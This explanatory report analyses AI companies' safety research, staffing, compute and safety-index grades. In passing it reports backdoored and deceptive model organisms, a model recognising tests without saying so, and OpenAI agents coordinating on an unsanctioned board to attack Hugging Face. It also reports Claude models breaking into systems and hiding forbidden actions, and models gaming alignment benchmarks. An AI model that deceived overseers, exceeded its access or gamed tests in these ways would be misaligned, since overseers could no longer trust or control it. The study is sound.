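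*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews papers in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI reported technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. It covers 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, sorted into eleven research areas, two of which contain no papers. It also assesses whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation or make its products more useful, whether or not the company cared about safety. The last column of the table summarizes these assessments.

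| Area | Papers | Aim | Commercial reason to do it, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Train models on people's judgments, even where people find the answers hard to judge | Strong: more helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | Indirect: better science, easier hiring, possible rules on explaining decisions |
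| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Keep systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | Strong: sales for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Strong: governments increasingly require tests |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to acquire resources and influence | Weak: may make products less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Make systems report their information and reasoning accurately | Strong: fewer false answers |
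| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Find safer alternatives to current methods, such as systems with mathematical proofs | Weak: distant and speculative |
| Unlearning | 2 (3%) | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | Some: privacy law and reassurance for regulators |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Build deliberately faulty models in order to study the fault | Negative: public alarm and legal liability |
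| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | Mixed: useful for products, but blame is hard to assign |
| Control | 0 | Limit the harm a model can do even if its goals conflict with its developer's | Weak: mainly wider deployment |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four offered companies some commercial return. Delaney and colleagues expected little or no direct gain in usefulness from research on power-seeking, safety by design, unlearning, model organisms and control. Those five areas account for 8 of the papers. Paper counts are a rough guide to effort, but if the proportions are approximately right, the argument from hiring applied to a small part of safety staff's work.

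However, research within a single area can differ in commercial usefulness. Delaney and colleagues included "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, under human feedback, though it was too undeveloped to help any chatbot on sale. They expected companies to favor human feedback techniques that would be useful in products sooner. A large human feedback team could therefore be doing product development, long-term safety research or both.

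Model organisms are the clearest case of research that a company might pay to avoid. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice when they can't experiment on people. In early 2024, a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to behave deceptively and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. Such a result can frighten customers and give legislators grounds for new rules. It can also hurt the company in court, because a developer is more likely to be found negligent if there is proof it knew how its product might fail. In the worked example, the commercial benefit s would be negative. Per dollar spent, publishing this research gives outsiders better evidence of a company's concern than publishing research on chatbot politeness.

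Delaney and colleagues use "reputation" for two different benefits. A chatbot that doesn't insult people protects its maker's reputation whether or not anyone thinks the maker is careful, so this benefit is part of s. The other benefit is being thought careful, which is part of R, the reward for a believable signal.

The analysis leaves out the companies' values because it was unclear how a wish to reduce risk would translate into a choice between research areas. It also warns that companies have reasons to keep some research unpublished. For example, attackers may use a paper on resisting attacks to work out what to try next.

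### What became of the neglected areas

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay neglected unless governments, philanthropists or academics paid for the work. Together these areas accounted for 3 of the 80 papers.

They allowed that Anthropic might continue with model organisms against its commercial interest, and it has. In November 2026, it published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which used models with planted faults, including hidden triggers for bad behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could help lead an auditor to the fault. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. This is awkward for any company that hopes to reassure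 regulators with unlearning, although the tests used publicly available models and not Anthropic's products.

Model organisms now have a practical use. To test its auditing tools, a company needs a model with a known fault for them to find. As auditing becomes part of preparing a product for release, the cost of building faulty models starts to resemble the cost of test equipment.

The 2024 count included no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because the search missed relevant work at DeepMind on cooperation between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had a weak incentive to study the subject because nobody would know whom to blame when several systems caused harm together. In the best-known case so far, however, all the systems belonged to OpenAI, which now has an obvious business reason to study how its agents behave in groups. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models,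 reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to safety by design, through a program to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Outsiders can infer something about the government's priorities from this funding, but nothing about the companies' priorities.

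A wider survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), found a different kind of neglect. It covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 of them from five large AI companies and the rest from six American universities. Unlike the survey by Delaney and colleagues, it included research on products already in use. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation or false answers.

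Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales or help someone sue. That is plausible, but the universities' figure was only 6 percent, and universities have no chatbot to protect. Another obstacle, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that only the companies have detailed records of how people use their systems. A company could also study its product's medical mistakes, fix them and publish nothing. A lack of papers on a subject therefore doesn't show that the work has no commercial value, because a company may keep the work private precisely because it is valuable.

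### How human feedback became a product technique

The largest area in the 2024 count began as safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which outputs people will like. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. It offered a way to train a system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot write as a formula. They demonstrated it on video games and simulated robots, which neither company was selling.

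Chatbots made training on human feedback commercially valuable. After its initial training, a language model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a request for a recipe with a list of similar requests instead of an answer. Human feedback trains it to do what the user evidently wants. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues judged that more useful models were the largest benefit companies got from such techniques.

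The 2017 research had no use in the products of the day, but it later proved commercially valuable. A company can anticipate such a windfall. In the worked example, a commercial benefit of 80 was enough for an uncommitted company to hire the team, and a one-in-ten chance of a discovery worth 800 has the same expected value. After ChatGPT, any executive could see that strange-looking safety research might make money, so funding it became weaker evidence of concern than in 2017.

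Some former employees also say that companies have become less hospitable to research without a commercial purpose. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that there was still room for such research as the commercial side grew, but he thought that staying insulated from commercial pressure was probably harder now. Another former employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched OpenAI's papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a paper to fail the review wondered why they should start the project. If that account is accurate, the review discouraged research with a negative s, which would have been the best evidence of commitment.

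### When a safety score measures something else

A company can also present ordinary progress as safety progress, a practice critics call safetywashing. To see how easily this could happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether models that score well on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are simply the more capable ones.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put these scores on a common scale and arranged them in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is

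capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They made the same comparison with the amount of computation used to train each model.

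Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

| Test of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
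|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a language model grades answers to 80 questions) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

MT-Bench thus correlated more strongly with general capability than the average capability test did with the other capability tests. A company could expect to score better on either test just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues consider the argument that alignment in this sense amounts to "business alignment", or fitting models to customers' preferences about code and summaries. The two correlations are what we would expect if that argument were right.

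The study doesn't show that alignment research is worthless. Both tests measure which answers people like, and a model can give likable answers but still misbehave when it controls a computer. Defenders of alignment research also worry that a model's abilities may carry over to unfamiliar situations when its good behavior does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist as models improve, the current benchmarks fail to capture them. That reply criticizes the benchmarks without weakening the case for the research. The correlations are also weaker evidence about causes because a company that can afford more computation can usually afford more safety work too. The models date from 2024, and the most capable ones in the published sample, such as Llama-3 70B, are far behind current systems.

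A benchmark with a low or negative correlation with capabilities would be more helpful for judging a company, since making the model bigger would not by itself raise the score. But Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect better behavior or training that taught the models to game the tests.

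Ren and colleagues want "AI safety" to mean research goals that can be measured separately from general capability. This definition would make safetywashing harder, but it would not identify research with no commercial use. For example, a filter that stops a customer service chatbot from swearing adds nothing to the model's abilities, but businesses will pay for it.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

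Interpretability is the hardest area to classify. Anthropic describes its team as studying how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". For years the team mainly aimed for a full account of the mechanisms inside a neural network, a result no customer was waiting for. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the plan as breaking models into interpretable components and working out how these interact to produce behavior.

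The 2024 survey supports the view that Anthropic was paying for something other than sales. Delaney and colleagues thought that most customers would barely notice progress in interpretability, yet Anthropic had published most of the papers in the area. They suggested that its particular values and history might explain this better than incentives common to all AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, a coauthor of the safetywashing study, gives a similar explanation, though he is critical of the work. He has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and, Transformer reports, attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, the money may have been badly spent, but it was spent out of conviction, which is what outsiders want a signal to show.

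Even so, the commercial benefit was never quite zero. Impressive interpretability papers attract technical recruits, and a company that understands its models better may find it easier to improve them. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has also made a direct business case, pointing out that some customers avoid AI in high-stakes financial settings because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that the law requires explanations for decisions such as mortgage assessments. Some of this demand has since appeared. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The bank's interest makes a market for such tools less hypothetical than it was in 2022, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic can sell them.

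By 2026 Anthropic was also using the team's research to prepare a model for release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one language model is trained to turn another's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. A third model then tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. The better the recovery, the more information the description must have preserved. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. The finding matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, and it matters to the business because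 Anthropic has to decide whether the product is ready.

Anthropic published the tool's code and versions trained for popular open models. A company that saw the method mainly as a commercial advantage would have had reason to keep it secret, although publishing also helps with recruitment.

In December 2026 the team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year and that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss trouble. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Anthropic now runs production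 monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

The 18-month deadline is for safety benefits, not revenue, but the two are hard to separate in production monitoring. A monitor that stops Claude from breaking into a stranger's computer protects the stranger and also spares Anthropic a lawsuit and a lost customer.

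The change may have an explanation other than commercial pressure. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on December 1, 2025, months before the most serious incidents, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems on which it could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said it was influenced by Anthropic's work on a Claude model that recognized tests. The two competing teams may have learned the same lesson about what their methods could do.

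The shift probably makes Anthropic's interpretability team more useful for safety in the next few years, but it also gives outsiders less reason to treat the team's budget as evidence that Anthropic cares about safety.

### Telling the two kinds of usefulness apart

Sorting safety research into commercial and non-commercial by team or research area does not work well. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and also develops the ideal persona for Claude, the company's main product. An outsider would be wrong to count all or none of this team's work as non-commercial, and a single training method might serve both purposes.

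A company has a commercial reason to fund safety research if the company would soon suffer without it. This covers most work on offensive answers, unreliable products and agents that attack other people's systems. The company has much less reason to fund research if the harm from not doing it would fall mainly on outsiders, or on everyone in ten years' time. Safety by design belongs in this second group, as does most research on systems far more capable than current ones. So do studies that would most likely give the company a reason to sell less, such as a demonstration that a popular training method makes models deceptive.

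Which safety research has no commercial use can change over time. As AI progress speeds up, distant harms come within the period companies plan for, and research on them stops being a commercial sacrifice even though the research itself is the same.

### What the incidents of 2026 did to the signal

The security incidents of summer 2026 caused a change of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, and another that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It announced changes to its security and alignment work. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

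According to an argument from September 2026, such responses imply that the same safety budget reveals less about a company's values after a serious incident than before it. Suppose a company spends on safety only until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. While its managers think serious incidents are unlikely, it stops early. After an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face, they expect larger losses, so the company spends more, even if nobody there cares about safety for its own sake.

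In the worked example, suppose a team that costs 200 a year reduces the yearly chance of an incident costing 1,000 from 15 percent to 5 percent, saving the company an expected 100 a year. The net cost to an uncommitted company falls from 200 to 100, which is less than the reward of 150 for being believed, so it now hires the team. A committed company that wanted to stand out would have to do more, such as spending another 100 on research with no commercial use. An uncommitted company would not copy this, because its total net cost would be 200, more than the reward. The total net cost would be at most 100 for a committed company that values the original team's work at 100.

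The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a company that spends more after an incident is indifferent to safety. A committed company would also spend more after learning from an attack that the danger was greater than it thought. But low spending has become more revealing. When safety work had little commercial value, a company without a safety team might have cared about safety but been unable to afford one. A company that still neglects to contain its agents after the summer of 2026 is ignoring its own interests as well as everyone else's.

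Research plays a small part in Anthropic's defense of its record. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic by listing actions from the past year that he said had been good for safety and commercially costly. The summary of his list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes support for a California safety law, strict filters against biological misuse and the delay of a model, but not the salaries of the interpretability or alignment teams. Amodei may have left these out because they were not new, but the omission fits the view that a frontier AI company no longer gives up much by employing such researchers.

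### Useful work is worth having anyway

People who want AI to be safe may not mind if commercially useful safety work fails to signal a company's commitment. A monitor that catches an agent attacking a hospital's network protects the hospital whatever the company's reasons for building it. Such work may even be more dependable than work with no commercial use, because a new chief executive with no interest in safety could still continue it to avoid lawsuits.

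However, a company acting from self-interest will fund work to prevent only the failures that customers, courts and journalists would notice, and it will reward staff for making those failures disappear from view. Someone who cares only about how many incidents are reported might be satisfied with training that teaches a model to hide its misbehavior. Researchers who care about the underlying problem are more likely to check for this, so their motives matter even when the company's do not.

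The September argument also raises a more disturbing possibility, that commercial safety work could reduce the pressure for better laws by preventing the small, visible failures that alarm governments. This is not a good reason for companies to tolerate such failures, because the failures would harm people and governments might respond badly or too late. The argument is more relevant to donors, since a philanthropist who funds research that a company would soon pay for anyway mostly saves the company money. Delaney and colleagues had already advised funders to consider what companies were likely to do by themselves. A donor who takes that advice in late 2026 has less reason to pay for better monitors and more reason to pay for methods that no company expects to use soon.

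## What outsiders can count: staff, papers and computing power

Spending on safety can persuade only people who know about it, and AI companies publish little about how much they spend. Outsiders can instead count many of the safety papers and some of the safety staff, but they know very little about how much computing power goes to safety.

### Safety staff

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent a survey to nine companies for its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). One question was how many full-time technical employees worked on each safety research team. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number. It reported "10+" people on a team that handles immediate product safety, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its restrictions.

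Estimates for the other companies come from outsiders. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate and concluded that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

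| Company | What it told the institute about its safety teams in 2026 | Second-hand estimate, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, no number | About 200 |
| Anthropic | Four teams "and more", no number | No separate figure |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer to this question | No separate figure |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and a security team, no number | Not counted |
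| xAI | Did not return the survey | Two or three |

If the figures in the last column come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together account for the remaining 170 or so people. Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a "safety" role, so the numbers are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The xAI figure does fit the institute's finding that the company showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

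An older estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put the whole field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, where two people working half-time count as one. Taken at face value, the two estimates would place about a third of the field at four companies, but they are from different years and may not cover the same jobs.

The choice of jobs matters a great deal. Take an invented company with 4,000 employees:

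| Staff counted | Number added | Running total | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the risks of advanced systems | 80 | 80 | 2% |
| Testers of dangerous abilities and builders of safeguards | 60 | 140 | 3.5% |
| Content moderators and abuse investigators | 120 | 260 | 6.5% |
| Security staff | 160 | 420 | 10.5% |
| Product policy staff | 60 | 480 | 12% |

This company could truthfully report any share from 2 to 12 percent. If it compared the 80 researchers with its 1,000 research staff instead of all employees, it could report 8 percent. A security engineer who prevents the theft of a dangerous model reduces risk, so the wider definitions are not dishonest. But any company with millions of customers needs moderators and security engineers, so employing them is weak evidence of commitment. Meta's answer to the institute listed a security team alongside an alignment team,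 which shows how easily the categories can be mixed.

A company can also change the count of its safety staff by reorganizing. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026. After a merger like this, a company could describe most of its researchers as working on safety, while an outsider who finds no separate safety team might count none, and both numbers would be misleading.

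Job advertisements are easier to check, because anyone can save a copy. The research group Epoch AI archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's advertisements daily in *Leading AI companies*. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in early March sales and related work made up 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. Research of every kind made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

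However, a job advertisement shows that a company wants to fill a post, not that anyone holds it. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might produce one hire, ten or none. The same problem affects a 2025 post, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. OpenAI may have lost interest in such staff, but a company also advertises less when its safety team is fully staffed and few people want to leave.

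### Papers

The institute's index lists technical safety publications from January 2023 to May 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compiled the entries up to July 2025, and the institute added later work and more companies. It includes research that might plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. It excludes work on general capabilities, papers on false answers, and the documents that companies release with new models.

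| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, Anthropic's output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measured safety's share of each company's publications. It used a language model to sort 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work by their titles alone. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

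Both results could be right, because a company that publishes more overall can produce more safety papers while their share of its output falls. But part of Anthropic's decline may come from the method. A commenter pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had apparently not searched. Finke also acknowledges that the analysis counts every publication equally, although a post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in a paper index.

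Another commenter raised a harder problem. Companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't work out from published papers what share of a company's research is on safety. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers, 40 of them on safety, and keeps another 900 capabilities projects secret. Safety is 40 percent of what outsiders see but 4 percent of what the company does. The error can run the other way at Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, making safety look like a smaller share of the total.

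Paper counts are easy to inflate. A company can divide one project into three papers or publish minor results that it would once have left unpublished. The counts also miss work that never becomes a paper, such as monitoring a company's own agents. Z.ai has a safety team but no papers on the institute's list. If OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, its nine papers in 2025 come to roughly one for every 22 people, so most of their work must have gone uncounted.

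### Computing power

Computing power would be a better measure of sacrifice, because a chip running a safety experiment can't serve a customer or train the next model at the same time. But outsiders know least about this measure, and they have heard about it mainly through occasional promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

Safety compute is the computing power a company gives to safety research, but the total depends on what counts as safety research. Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Tests before release could be counted as research or as ordinary quality control. Misuse monitors run all day on customers' conversations and could use far more computing power than the experiments of the people who designed them.

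Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 600 to serve customers and 400 for research and training. Its safety researchers use 20 of the 400 for experiments, which is 2 percent of the total, or 5 percent of research and training. Monitoring uses 40 of the 600 units that serve customers. If the company counts those as safety too, safety's share rises to 6 percent of the total. If it then divides the 60 safety units by the 400 for research and training, it can announce 15 percent, although 40 of the 60 were not part of the 400.

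The date when the denominator is measured matters as much as what it includes, because these companies grow so quickly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year. At that rate, a fixed sum that starts as 20 percent of the computing budget will be 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two. A company could therefore keep its promise while safety research became a much smaller share of its work.

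A company can also allot computing power that its researchers never get to use, if the chips arrive late or a product launch takes priority. The amount used is therefore more informative than the amount allotted, but it doesn't measure the quality of the research. A mathematician looking for a proof that a training method is safe may need few chips, and a badly designed experiment can waste thousands.

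### How the AI Safety Index treats research and resources

The institute's summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety |
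|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

Small differences between letter grades mean little. A C+ appears to require a score of 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, but one line of the institute's text lists its grade as a C+.

Research counts mainly under existential safety, the domain that covers extreme risks from future systems. The domain has four indicators: a company's strategy, its monitoring of AI used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. For technical research, the experts received the list of publications described above. If they had weighted all indicators within a domain equally, that list would have determined about 4 percent of the overall grade. But the institute set no weights, and the list seems to have counted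 for more than an equal share of its domain. The experts found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leaders and placed them above the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers.

None of the 37 indicators measures the number of safety staff, their budget or their computing power. But the experts slightly raised the safety framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams, even though neither company has published a framework. A company could therefore improve its grade at little expense by setting up a small, named safety team.

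Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, with the survey as a supplement. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so not answering can lower a company's grade, but this apparently wasn't enough to persuade xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral to respond. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify individual claims, must assume that official reports are truthful, and can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice.

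eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a given model performs in use, and calls the index more helpful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products. One of the institute's reviewers made a similar complaint about the index's current harms domain, which relies heavily on benchmarks.

Some of the indicators measure agreement with a policy, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. An executive could reject that proposal and still run a careful company. The panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers behind a C gave similar grades or very different ones. The institute does publish the underlying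 evidence and the survey answers, which are more useful than the letter grade for judging a particular company.

### When AI agents do the research

Headcount was a rough measure of research effort as long as people did the research, but that is changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, meaning what a customer would have paid. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, which is more than the base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 that OpenAI was offering for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

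Some researchers use far more than the median, up to $23,000 a day according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The example below combines these numbers. Companies A and B each employ 100 safety researchers, but B gives them a tenth as much AI. Company C employs ten and gives them AI at the highest reported rate. Each researcher earns $370,000, the middle of the advertised range.

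| Company | Safety researchers | AI use per person per day | Salaries per year | AI use per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $2,400 | $37 million | $60 million | $97 million |
| B | 100 | $240 | $37 million | $6 million | $43 million |
| C | 10 | $23,000 | $3.7 million | $57.5 million | $61.2 million |

By headcount, A and B look equally committed and C looks far less so. But A spends more than twice as much as B in total, and C spends more than B with a tenth of the staff. The table leaves out the chips for training experimental models, and including them could widen the gaps.

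List prices may exaggerate the sacrifice, because a company that runs its own models pays only for chips and electricity. If that came to a quarter of the list price, the totals would be $52 million for A, $38.5 million for B and about $18 million for C, which would put C last again. The right price depends on what else the company could do with the chips. An hour of safety research costs about what customers would have paid when they are waiting for capacity, but very little when chips are idle, such as late at night.

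Outsiders also can't simply add AI agents to the staff count. OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures running time, converted into eight-hour days, and includes agents that other agents started. On this basis, a company with 100 safety researchers could claim the equivalent of 410, even if many of the agents were repeating each other's work or making no progress.

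The value of an agent-workday depends on the task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A safety team that mostly watches experiments may therefore gain much more from agents than one that has to build new tools, and outsiders rarely know which kind of team a company has.

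Staff still matter because they choose the research questions and notice when a result looks suspiciously good. They can also resign and explain why, which outsiders may value as much as their research. A staff count is therefore still useful, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how much safety research a company does.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A company that wanted outsiders to believe its numbers would first have to define what it counts as safety work. It could list separately the people who study future systems, test models, build safeguards, moderate content and protect its networks, so that readers could decide which groups to count. It would also separate the computing power used for experiments from that used to monitor customers' conversations. For work that serves both safety and product development, it would need to state a rule, for example that a training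 method counts as product development once the company uses it in a model on sale.

Each safety figure should be divided by the matching total, so safety researchers by all researchers, and computing power for safety experiments by all computing power for research and training. Because agents do so much of the work, it would also help to know how much AI the typical safety researcher uses compared with the typical researcher elsewhere in the company, a ratio that would have been enough to expose company B.

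Figures should cover a period, preferably a year, because a company can assign people to a team just before a survey and move them off it afterward. They should reflect the work done and the computing power used, not the amounts budgeted. If the company changes its definition of safety work, it should recalculate the figures for earlier years.

A complete statement could be short. For example, a company might report that in 2026 an average of 80 of its 1,000 research staff worked mainly on the risks of advanced systems, that these staff used 5 percent of its computing power for research and training, and that the median safety researcher used 90 percent as much AI as the company's median researcher. Companies are reluctant to disclose their total computing power, but these shares would reveal little about it.

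Someone outside the company, perhaps an auditor, then has to check the statement. They could use payroll records to confirm that the 80 people exist, and logs of which chips were assigned to which projects to confirm the 5 percent. Since the company chooses the labels in those logs, the checker should also pick some projects at random, read what they were for and talk to the people who ran them.

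## Whether safety teams last: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

The argument from hiring assumes that a company cannot easily get rid of a safety team. OpenAI has the longest record for testing this, because it has created several prominent safety teams since 2023 and has ended or reorganized most of them, including the best known, Superalignment, which lasted ten months.

### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wrote that it had no solution to this problem, that such systems could arrive within the decade, and that they might cause human extinction. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and to convince other researchers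 in that time that the solution worked.

They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. They would need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. They would search the resulting system for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its inner workings. To test this search, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it detected them. All of this takes a great deal of computing power, because testing a method for supervising powerful models requires running such models.

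OpenAI therefore promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. The words "secured to date" tied the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work would add to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safer.

The computing power was the more impressive part of the offer. Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the existing alignment team had joined Superalignment, so OpenAI was already paying part of the new team. He also wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

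### How the team ended

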